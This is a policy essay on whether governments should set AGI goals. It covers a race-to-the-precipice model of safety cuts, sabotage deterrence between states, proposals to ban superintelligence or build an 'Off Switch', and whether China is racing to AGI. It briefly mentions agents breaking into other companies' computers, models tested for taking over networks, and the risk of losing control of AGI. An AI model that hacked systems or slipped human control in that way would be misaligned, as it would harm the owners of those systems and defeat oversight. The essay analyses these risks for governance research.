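The strategic argument for a national goal is that a country without one will lack direction while its rival organises. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo to the incoming president, pointed out that the United States had no named AGI programme and was running "pilot programs" instead of large ones. It proposed several national AGI projects in parallel, including a computing cluster on a military base under a general's command.

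A shared goal would help officials to coordinate. A large data centre needs land, permits, power lines, chips and staff, and different agencies control each of them. If the president has said that AGI comes first, the agencies know which requests to prioritise. But other projects may then have to wait, such as a hospital that needs the same electrical transformer. A government can also speed up permits for every data centre without setting a goal for what AI models should be able to do.

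A national project might also give researchers steadier funding than yearly budgets do. The Special Competitive Studies Project suggested an infrastructure bank that could offer loans and buy shares over long periods. But a famous goal attracts money while it remains exciting, and the funding can end once the goal is reached. During the Apollo program, NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing, and NASA later cancelled the last three planned missions.

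Public control is a stronger argument for a national goal. If AGI gives its owner great economic and military power, many people would prefer the owner to answer to voters. When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of losing control of AGI, he replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. That answer leaves out the private American companies now trying to build it. It also doesn't fit his plan well, because the plan relies on contracts, and a contract gives the government only the rights written into it. Public control would require terms on ownership, access and the right to halt training, none of which the Commission proposed.

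Security is probably the best reason for the state to be involved. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign government from stealing a model's weights without their own government's help. A state can vet staff, share intelligence and guard buildings. However, putting the work in a single project would also give spies one place to target. Despite the Manhattan Project's extreme secrecy, Soviet spies obtained enough of its work that the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of an American one. The government could offer the same protection to private laboratories, which would improve security without a race.

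### The case against

A government that wants to fund AGI has to choose one of the competing definitions. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, observe that companies tend to define AGI around what their own models do well. A government that relied on its contractors for a definition could end up paying for what they had already built.

Supporters can reply that a government doesn't need to settle what intelligence is to set a goal. Kennedy asked for a landing on the Moon, which was much easier to define than "mastery of space". A government could similarly ask for AI systems that pass a secret set of tasks in medicine, engineering and software. This is a good answer, but it replaces AGI with a narrower goal, and researchers would neglect whatever the tasks left out, as they did in DARPA's programmes in the 1970s and 1980s.

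A crash project could also hold back other research. If it took most of the available chips and the best engineers, a university group would find it hard to test a different idea. Chessen and Martell note that companies already put huge sums into one family of methods, and they want public money to go to alternatives, partly in case China succeeds with one of them. The Special Competitive Studies Project proposes running several projects at once, which it thinks the country could do because AGI depends on more than hardware. But three projects sharing 27 million chips equally would have nine million each, so the government would lose much of the advantage of pooling them.

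Ball asked what the government would add if giant data centres turned out to be unnecessary. His question is harder to answer now that companies have decided to build them anyway. The usual economic reason for public research is that companies won't pay for it, but they are willing to pay for larger models.

Concentrated power is the objection that is hardest to address through better management. Whoever ran a successful project would control a workforce of capable machines that need not share the public's values or fear prison. An official planning to stay in office illegally would normally need thousands of soldiers and civil servants to cooperate, but with these machines might need far fewer. Defenders of a public project correctly reply that the unelected heads of a few companies already hold much of this power. But a government already controls the army, the police and the tax system,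 so giving it AGI would concentrate power more than giving AGI to a company. In either case, splitting the power to approve, use and stop the models between different bodies would reduce the danger.

A national goal might also provoke the race it is meant to win. If the United States announced that it intended to reach AGI first and keep it, Chinese leaders who had cared mainly about factories and phones would have a reason to pursue it too. The United States might not win, either. Ball quotes Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst, who thought China could gather its chips near its large dams and power them there within about six months if it chose to. Commissioners such as Helberg would answer that China is already racing, in which case holding back gains nothing. Whether a national goal would provoke a race therefore depends largely on what the Chinese government already intends.

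### A race between two teams

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In the model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance that the AI works as intended and a 30% chance of a disaster that ruins everyone.

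A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is called enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A is 0.2 ahead of team B in capability, both teams know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.8, B can win by choosing slightly less than 0.6, for an expected payoff of almost 0.6. If B lets A win, it expects only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. B will therefore cut its safety, and A has to cut its own to stay ahead.

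A can stop cutting safety at 0.4. To win, B would then have to go below 0.2, and its expected payoff would be less than 0.2. Letting A win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to B, so B gains nothing by cutting further. A wins with a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Without a rival, A would have chosen a safety level of 1 and faced no risk.

The general rule for two teams that know each other's capabilities is:

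winner's safety level = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

| Chance of disaster | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Lead of 0.05 | 80% | 90% | 95% |

Both sides can use this result. A crash project might make the race safer by increasing the country's lead, but it might also make rivals more hostile. If the project doubled the lead from 0.1 to 0.2 and doubled enmity from 0.25 to 0.5, the winner's safety level would stay at 0.4. An agreement to share the benefits of AGI would reduce enmity without requiring anyone to give up a lead.

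More surprisingly, disaster can become more likely when teams know their own and each other's capabilities. Suppose that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, enmity is 1, and neither of two teams knows either capability. Each then chooses a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. If both teams know both capabilities, the winner's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%. Teams have a strong reason to reduce safety when they know the race is close, but without that information they don't know whether reducing it would help.

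The percentages come from the model's assumptions and shouldn't be read as forecasts. The most important assumption is that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. In practice, some safety work makes an AI system more reliable and therefore more useful, and a developer whose agents break into other companies' computers may have to stop and fix the agents. The model also has only one winner, no binding agreements, and two teams that judge the risk correctly. If real teams underestimate the risk, the race is more dangerous than the calculation suggests. If second place is still valuable, as it usually is in business, teams are under less pressure to neglect safety.

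### Threatening to sabotage the winner

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would probably stop a country's attempt to build superintelligence. A country that built it first could dominate its rivals, or could lose control of the system and harm them by accident. Rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project. They could steal information from it, corrupt its training runs with cyberattacks or, in an extreme case, bomb its data centres. If every government expects this, none will make a serious attempt. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

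*Superintelligence Strategy* opposes a Manhattan Project for AGI because rivals could sabotage it. The original could be hidden in the New Mexico desert, but a modern one would need a vast data centre that satellites could see. The Special Competitive Studies Project also took sabotage seriously, but it wanted the United States to pursue AGI and the president to have options to destroy or delay foreign AGI systems used as weapons against the country.

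In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that mutual sabotage would stay stable. It works only if governments can see each other's projects clearly and damage them reliably. This may be possible while training needs many thousands of advanced chips in large buildings, but it would become much harder if developers needed fewer chips or spread them out. Security also has to keep out terrorists while remaining weak enough for a rival government's spies to get in. A national project that protected its models from rival spies would therefore weaken the deterrent.

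Mutual sabotage also differs from nuclear deterrence because the trigger for an attack is less clear. A missile launch is easy to recognize, but a training run for a slightly better chatbot looks much like one for a superintelligence. Governments would have to decide what level of capability justified sabotage, and they would have the same trouble defining it as a ministry setting a funding target. A government could attack too early because it misread a test, or wait too long because the result was ambiguous. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under both mutual sabotage and a US national project.

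### A level that nobody may reach

Some people want governments to forbid the goal. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

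The statement described superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. That is very close to the second half of the Commission's definition of AGI, which USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) still cited in March. The Commission had therefore asked Congress to race to almost the same level of capability that the signatories wanted to outlaw.

A prohibition needs the same four parts as a capability target, except that a rule for lifting it replaces the deadline. The statement gives a rough capability level and two conditions for lifting the ban, but it doesn't say who would decide whether scientists agreed or the public approved. A ban also has to take effect before anyone builds a superintelligence, whereas a ministry with a target can wait until a laboratory claims success and then test the model.

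Proposals for enforcing a ban therefore usually limit something that officials can measure in advance. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt frontier AI development, mainly by monitoring specialised chips. In November 2025 they and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers extinction the likely result of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Berg and Ho thought a crash project could manage a run 200,000 times larger. The limit is below the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model that people can already download, so the treaty would forbid training new models on that scale.

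Barnett and Scher rate a halt as the safest of the four scenarios they compare, with a low risk of losing control and of war. They also say it would be difficult to carry out, incomplete as a strategy, and likely to delay the benefits of AI, possibly for decades. These ratings are their own judgements, and someone who thinks controlling advanced AI is a manageable engineering problem would give the delay much more weight. For example, a patient might miss out on a cure that AI would have discovered in 2030. A country could also cheat on a halt, especially as better training methods reduce the number of chips it would have to hide.

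These ideas have reached American politics faster than the Commission's did. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes proposals with support in both parties, ranging from compulsory "kill switches" to a ban on superintelligence, and reports that one newly elected Democrat campaigned for a pause in AI development. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. In the same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two much more modest AI safety bills. Even in the new Congress, any ban would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

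## Do China and the West differ as much as is said?

The case for an American AGI programme depends partly on whether China is racing to build AGI, which analysts dispute. Some believe that pursuing AGI is Chinese state policy. Others think the Chinese government mainly wants AI used in factories, hospitals and phones, and that American companies are the ones racing. Both groups often compare Chinese ministries with American companies, which makes the two countries look more different than they are. The two governments are more alike, since neither has set a national capability target for AGI.

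### The case that China is pursuing AGI

Matthew Johnson makes this case most forcefully in a 2025 article for the Jamestown Foundation. He calls AGI a "top-priority project" in the Communist Party's technology planning and argues that it goes together with wide adoption of AI. In his view, selling AI products brings in money and public support, while frontier research gives China technology that no foreign government can cut off. If he is right, China's plans to use AI in factories and phones are not evidence against an AGI programme.

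That is a sound point, but Johnson also needs evidence that the programme exists, and much of his evidence is indirect. In 2018 Xi Jinping urged scientists to venture into the uncharted zones of AI. Johnson says this presupposed AGI ambitions, though Xi didn't use the term. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its units to coordinate "general large models" with models for particular industries. Johnson concludes that AGI had become part of industrial strategy, but "general large model" is also the usual Chinese term for the kind of model behind a chatbot.

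To show what the party-state now believes, Johnson also quotes Alibaba's chief executive, who said that AGI was a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. But few people would accept a speech by OpenAI's Sam Altman as proof of what the US government believes.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang have argued for years at CSET that China is serious about AGI. CSET's *Summary of "China's Cognitive AI Research"* describes a study of hundreds of Chinese and English papers, many of them about giving machines reasoning, common sense and even motivation. It concludes that China is moving towards broadly capable AI "as a matter of state policy". The papers are good evidence that many credible Chinese scientists want to build AGI, but weaker evidence of state policy, because scientists choose many of their own topics and describe their work ambitiously to win grants. The study of Wuhan by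 Hannas and colleagues has the same weakness.

Better evidence comes from Gao Wen, who heads a major state laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI. According to ChinaTalk, he wrote in the *People's Daily* in February 2025 that AI was moving from its "weak" to its "strong" form, and called it a commanding height in great-power competition. Gao is an adviser, so he could have been trying to persuade the leadership rather than speaking for it.

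### The case that China puts applications first

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke take the opposite view in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025). They report that most of China's influential policy advisers see current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They add that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority and that there was no sign of a Manhattan Project-style investment in it.

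ChinaTalk's staged debate also ends in the sceptic's favour. One of its best pieces of evidence is a 2023 *People's Daily* article, published a couple of months after the Politburo first used the term *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The article explained the term by contrasting AI that does one job with AI that does many. Such articles often guide officials on how to understand a new phrase, and this one contained no call to prepare for machines that could outthink people.

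The sceptic also cites a statement by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who leads the party's science and technology commission, that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition" in AI. This is weak evidence, because a diplomat would say it whatever China intended. The licensing rules are stronger evidence, because they slow Chinese companies down. Baidu had a demonstration version of its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for a licence to release it to the public.

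Beijing's limits on foreign chips may be the strongest evidence that it is not sprinting to AGI. When the United States relaxed its controls on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026). A government that expected AGI within two years, and thought everything depended on getting there first, would presumably buy every good chip it could, while one that expected a long contest might prefer to have its own factories. The limits are still compatible with wanting AGI eventually.

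One weakness in the sceptics' case is that they infer a lack of intent from cautious wording and the absence of a visible programme, but a secret programme would look much the same from outside.

*How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (Qian, 2026) shows why wording can mislead even without secrecy. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, published work on a system that feeds records of AI agents using tools directly back into the model's training. The laboratory claimed the system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Many American researchers would call this an attempt at recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and some of them consider recursive self-improvement the main route to AGI. The laboratory didn't use that term and described the work in the language of the government's "AI+" adoption targets.

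Second, the title of Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's paper compares a country with another country's companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all named AGI as their aim, so some Chinese companies are in the race too, although they have far less computing power.

Public statements probably exaggerate the difference, because people in the two countries are rewarded for saying different things. As Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke point out, American companies invoke a race with China when they ask for power stations, access to copyrighted data and an end to state regulation. Chinese scientists who want to work on AGI have reason to explain how it will help manufacturing. An American laboratory that talks about beating a rival could be doing nearly the same research as a Chinese one that talks about raising productivity.

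### Pursuing and racing

Part of the disagreement is about what the question means. In the ChinaTalk debate, being convinced of AGI means expecting AI that surpasses people in nearly every kind of thinking, probably within years rather than decades. By that standard most governments are unconvinced, including several that spend heavily on AI. China can fund AGI research at BIGAI and elsewhere without believing that AGI is close or concentrating its resources on it. The evidence supports the claim that the Chinese state pursues AGI in this modest sense, but not Johnson's claim that AGI is a top priority.

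Most of the 2026 analyses take a similar position. Brookings thinks China is in several other races, to make models cheaper to run, get people to use them, and put them into cars and robots. It attributes this partly to policy and partly to a shortage of chips and capital. Chan told Congress in April that China does have something like a Manhattan Project, but for making semiconductors. More chips would help a future AGI programme, but also every other industry that uses computers.

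*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington national security think tank, gives AGI somewhat more weight. It considers four interpretations of Chinese policy and finds a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. It concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and may never do so. In Qian's summary, Beijing is curious about AGI but not convinced of it.

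Analysts who consider China a serious threat don't necessarily think it is racing to AGI. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that China, with backing from state policy and capital, deliberately gives away its AI models to make other countries depend on them. This strategy for spreading technology could succeed even if nobody ever built AGI.

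If chips became plentiful, China's reason for emphasising applications would matter a great deal. A government that had chosen applications only because it lacked chips might switch to building enormous models. An essay in American Affairs suggests that the Chinese state may sincerely prefer applications, in which case it would mostly use better chips for those. Beijing's limits on H200 imports give this view some support. But Qian thinks that the shortage of computing power and the belief in China's approach have grown together, since researchers who can't get computing power have good reason to favour theories of intelligence that need less of it.

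### The same questions for four governments

The table covers what each government has done at national or EU level. It leaves out individual projects, some of which do have technical targets.

| | Is AGI named? | Is a level set? | Who pays for advanced AI? | What do officials measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | As a subject for the Pentagon to study; "Super Intelligence" means all AI | No | Mostly companies; also federal grants, laboratories and contracts | Abilities of American and Chinese models |
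| China | As something to "explore" | No | Companies, state banks and funds, local governments, research grants | Size of the industry, use of AI, computing capacity, forbidden content |
| European Union | As a forecast about the next models | No | The EU, member states and private investors | Chips, use by companies, training compute |
| United Kingdom | As a possible result of current trends | No | Government for public computing; companies for their own models | Computing capacity, abilities of frontier models |

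China and the EU come closest to saying they want AGI. The American government has said less than either about AGI as a goal of public funding, even though American companies are nearest to building it.

The clearest difference is in what officials measure. British and American testers check whether a model can take over a computer network, while Chinese ministries mostly count products and users. In September 2026, the industry ministry planned to extend AI coding tools to more than 20,000 software companies by 2028 and to build 100 model applications for AI agents, according to *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026). In December, it announced that over 30% of large industrial firms already used AI and that the core AI industry had passed 1.2 trillion yuan, according to *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона*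 (2026), an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

The State Council's 2017 plan set a target of a 1 trillion yuan core AI industry by 2030. Unless officials have changed what they count, China met this target, its best-known AI goal, about four years early.

### Companies spend far more than governments

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned early in 2026 to spend about $650 billion on AI that year, according to Brookings, and have since raised their plans. The $650 billion is more than 200 times the best estimate of annual US federal spending on AI research, which is about $3 billion and dates from 2024. The comparison is rough, because the companies' money is mostly for data centres that will also serve ordinary customers, while the federal money is for research. But even if only a tenth of the companies' money went to developing frontier models, that tenth would be more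 than 20 times the federal figure.

The gap is similarly large in Europe. The UK's 2026–27 budget for public computing and investment in AI companies is about £290 million, roughly what the four American companies planned to spend every five hours.

In China the state's share looks much larger. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Spread evenly over time, the sums announced for the Bank of China's AI programme and the national venture fund come to about $35 billion a year, nearly twice Alibaba's figure. However, most of that is loans and investments rather than grants, and Alibaba is only one company. Even so, an ambitious Chinese laboratory seems more likely than an American one to need the state's help to grow.

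This helps explain why the US government has less need to announce an AGI goal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have that goal, and investors pay for it. If the president wants the country to reach AGI first, he can leave the goal to these companies and provide what they can't buy, such as permits, diplomatic support and limits on what rivals can import. He also avoids blame if AGI takes 30 years. A government without such companies must either pay for frontier models itself or do without them, and if it asks for billions in public money, people will want to know what the money is for.

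Export controls show that a government can act on a belief in AGI without making AGI an official goal. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, several of the people behind the American chip controls of October 2022 had worked together at CSET and the White House science office, and one had earlier researched existential risk. After the release of ChatGPT, key officials in the Biden administration grew more concerned about AGI. A search for numbered targets alone would have missed this influence on American policy, and could miss a similar influence in Beijing.

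The argument about companies better explains why the US has not named an AGI goal than why the EU has not. The EU has no developer that can spend like Google, so it should have more reason to name an AGI goal, yet it has promised data centres instead. South Korea is in a similar position but set a target relative to the best models. The lack of a dominant AI company therefore doesn't determine whether a government sets a target.

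Chinese analysts can also read too much into American documents. The Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying, writing for China-US Focus, describes a series of US executive orders since 2019 as a strategy for leadership in AGI. The titles he cites refer only to "artificial intelligence", and "AGI" in the English version may be a translation of the ambiguous Chinese term. He infers a focus on AGI from broad US statements about technological leadership, roughly as Johnson does from Chinese ones.

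### Neither side is one actor

The West has no common policy on AGI. The British government tests frontier models closely but funds hardly any of them. The EU regulates models by the computing power used to train them and wants its own data centres. In Washington, one advisory commission asked for a crash programme to build AGI, while the main thing the House committees propose to build is an American alternative to cheap Chinese open models. This alternative would need to be good and inexpensive but would not have to be AGI. Florida has tried to restrict OpenAI's development of new models. These policies differ from each other more than the United States and China differ in their emphasis on technological leadership.

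China's central government is more cautious about AGI than many local governments. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a general AI competition that attracted more than 120 companies, and set up a new centre for bringing general AI into industry. The region is one of China's eight national hubs for data centres, so it had a commercial reason to host the event whether or not AGI was close. Local officials can use the term to attract investors, and others will bear most of the cost if the technology never arrives.

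DigiChina notes that the Five-Year Plan's curbs on wasteful data centres give central planners more say over where computing capacity goes. This could be a first step towards a national AGI project, because pooling chips requires control over where they are. But a government that only wanted to stop spending money on unused data centres would impose the same curbs.

In robotics, too, local and scientific aims overlap but are not the same. Local governments have funded centres where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks, partly under human control, to produce training data. Scientists who think intelligence needs a body see this as a step towards AGI. Qian thinks the state is probably motivated by the shrinking workforce.

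### What would change the picture?

The most convincing sign of a Chinese race to AGI would be a large share of the country's best chips going to one laboratory. In June 2026 China had 2,185 exaflops of computing capacity for AI, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). If officials count operations at 16-bit precision, this is equivalent to about 2.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. A developer given a tenth of that capacity would have more than twice the computing power of the largest planned European sites. A project of that size would be hard to hide completely, because it would need a lot of electricity in one place and take chips from other users.

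A named programme with its own director and budget would also count, especially if Beijing told its best researchers to leave other work for it. A numerical target for model capability would count too. Johnson predicted in 2025 that Beijing would soon set more prescriptive targets for computing power, model capability and the use of agents. The industry ministry has since set numerical targets for agent applications, but the main national plans still have none for capability.

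Greater secrecy would also be a useful sign. China's leading companies now give away many of their best models, which is hard to reconcile with a race for a decisive advantage. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on China's main AI conference, says that laboratory leaders reported no government pressure to stop doing so, although public reports said Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced models. Restrictions would suggest that officials had begun to see the models as strategic assets, but they could also be a bargaining move in a trade dispute.

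The purpose of pooling data is less clear than that of pooling chips, because AGI laboratories, hospitals and banks could all use the data. In October 2026 China founded a state company, National Data Group, to combine national data and make it available across industries and regions. Ding Xuexiang said at its launch that this would strengthen China's position in developing AI, according to the Russian technology site iXBT.

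The application-first reading would gain support if chips became plentiful and China still spread them among many users. It would also gain support if officials kept judging success by adoption after a Chinese company had caught up with the frontier, because being behind could no longer explain that choice. A few more years of adoption targets during a chip shortage would be much weaker evidence.

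The equivalent signs in Washington would be funding for the commission's crash programme, or a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" with a specific capability level and a deadline. Jay Clayton's task force could recommend either.

Waiting for official language to change would be risky, because it may change late or not at all. CNAS recommends that the United States track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems against key thresholds. That would help detect cases like the Shanghai laboratory, where researchers work on self-improving AI under the heading of adoption.
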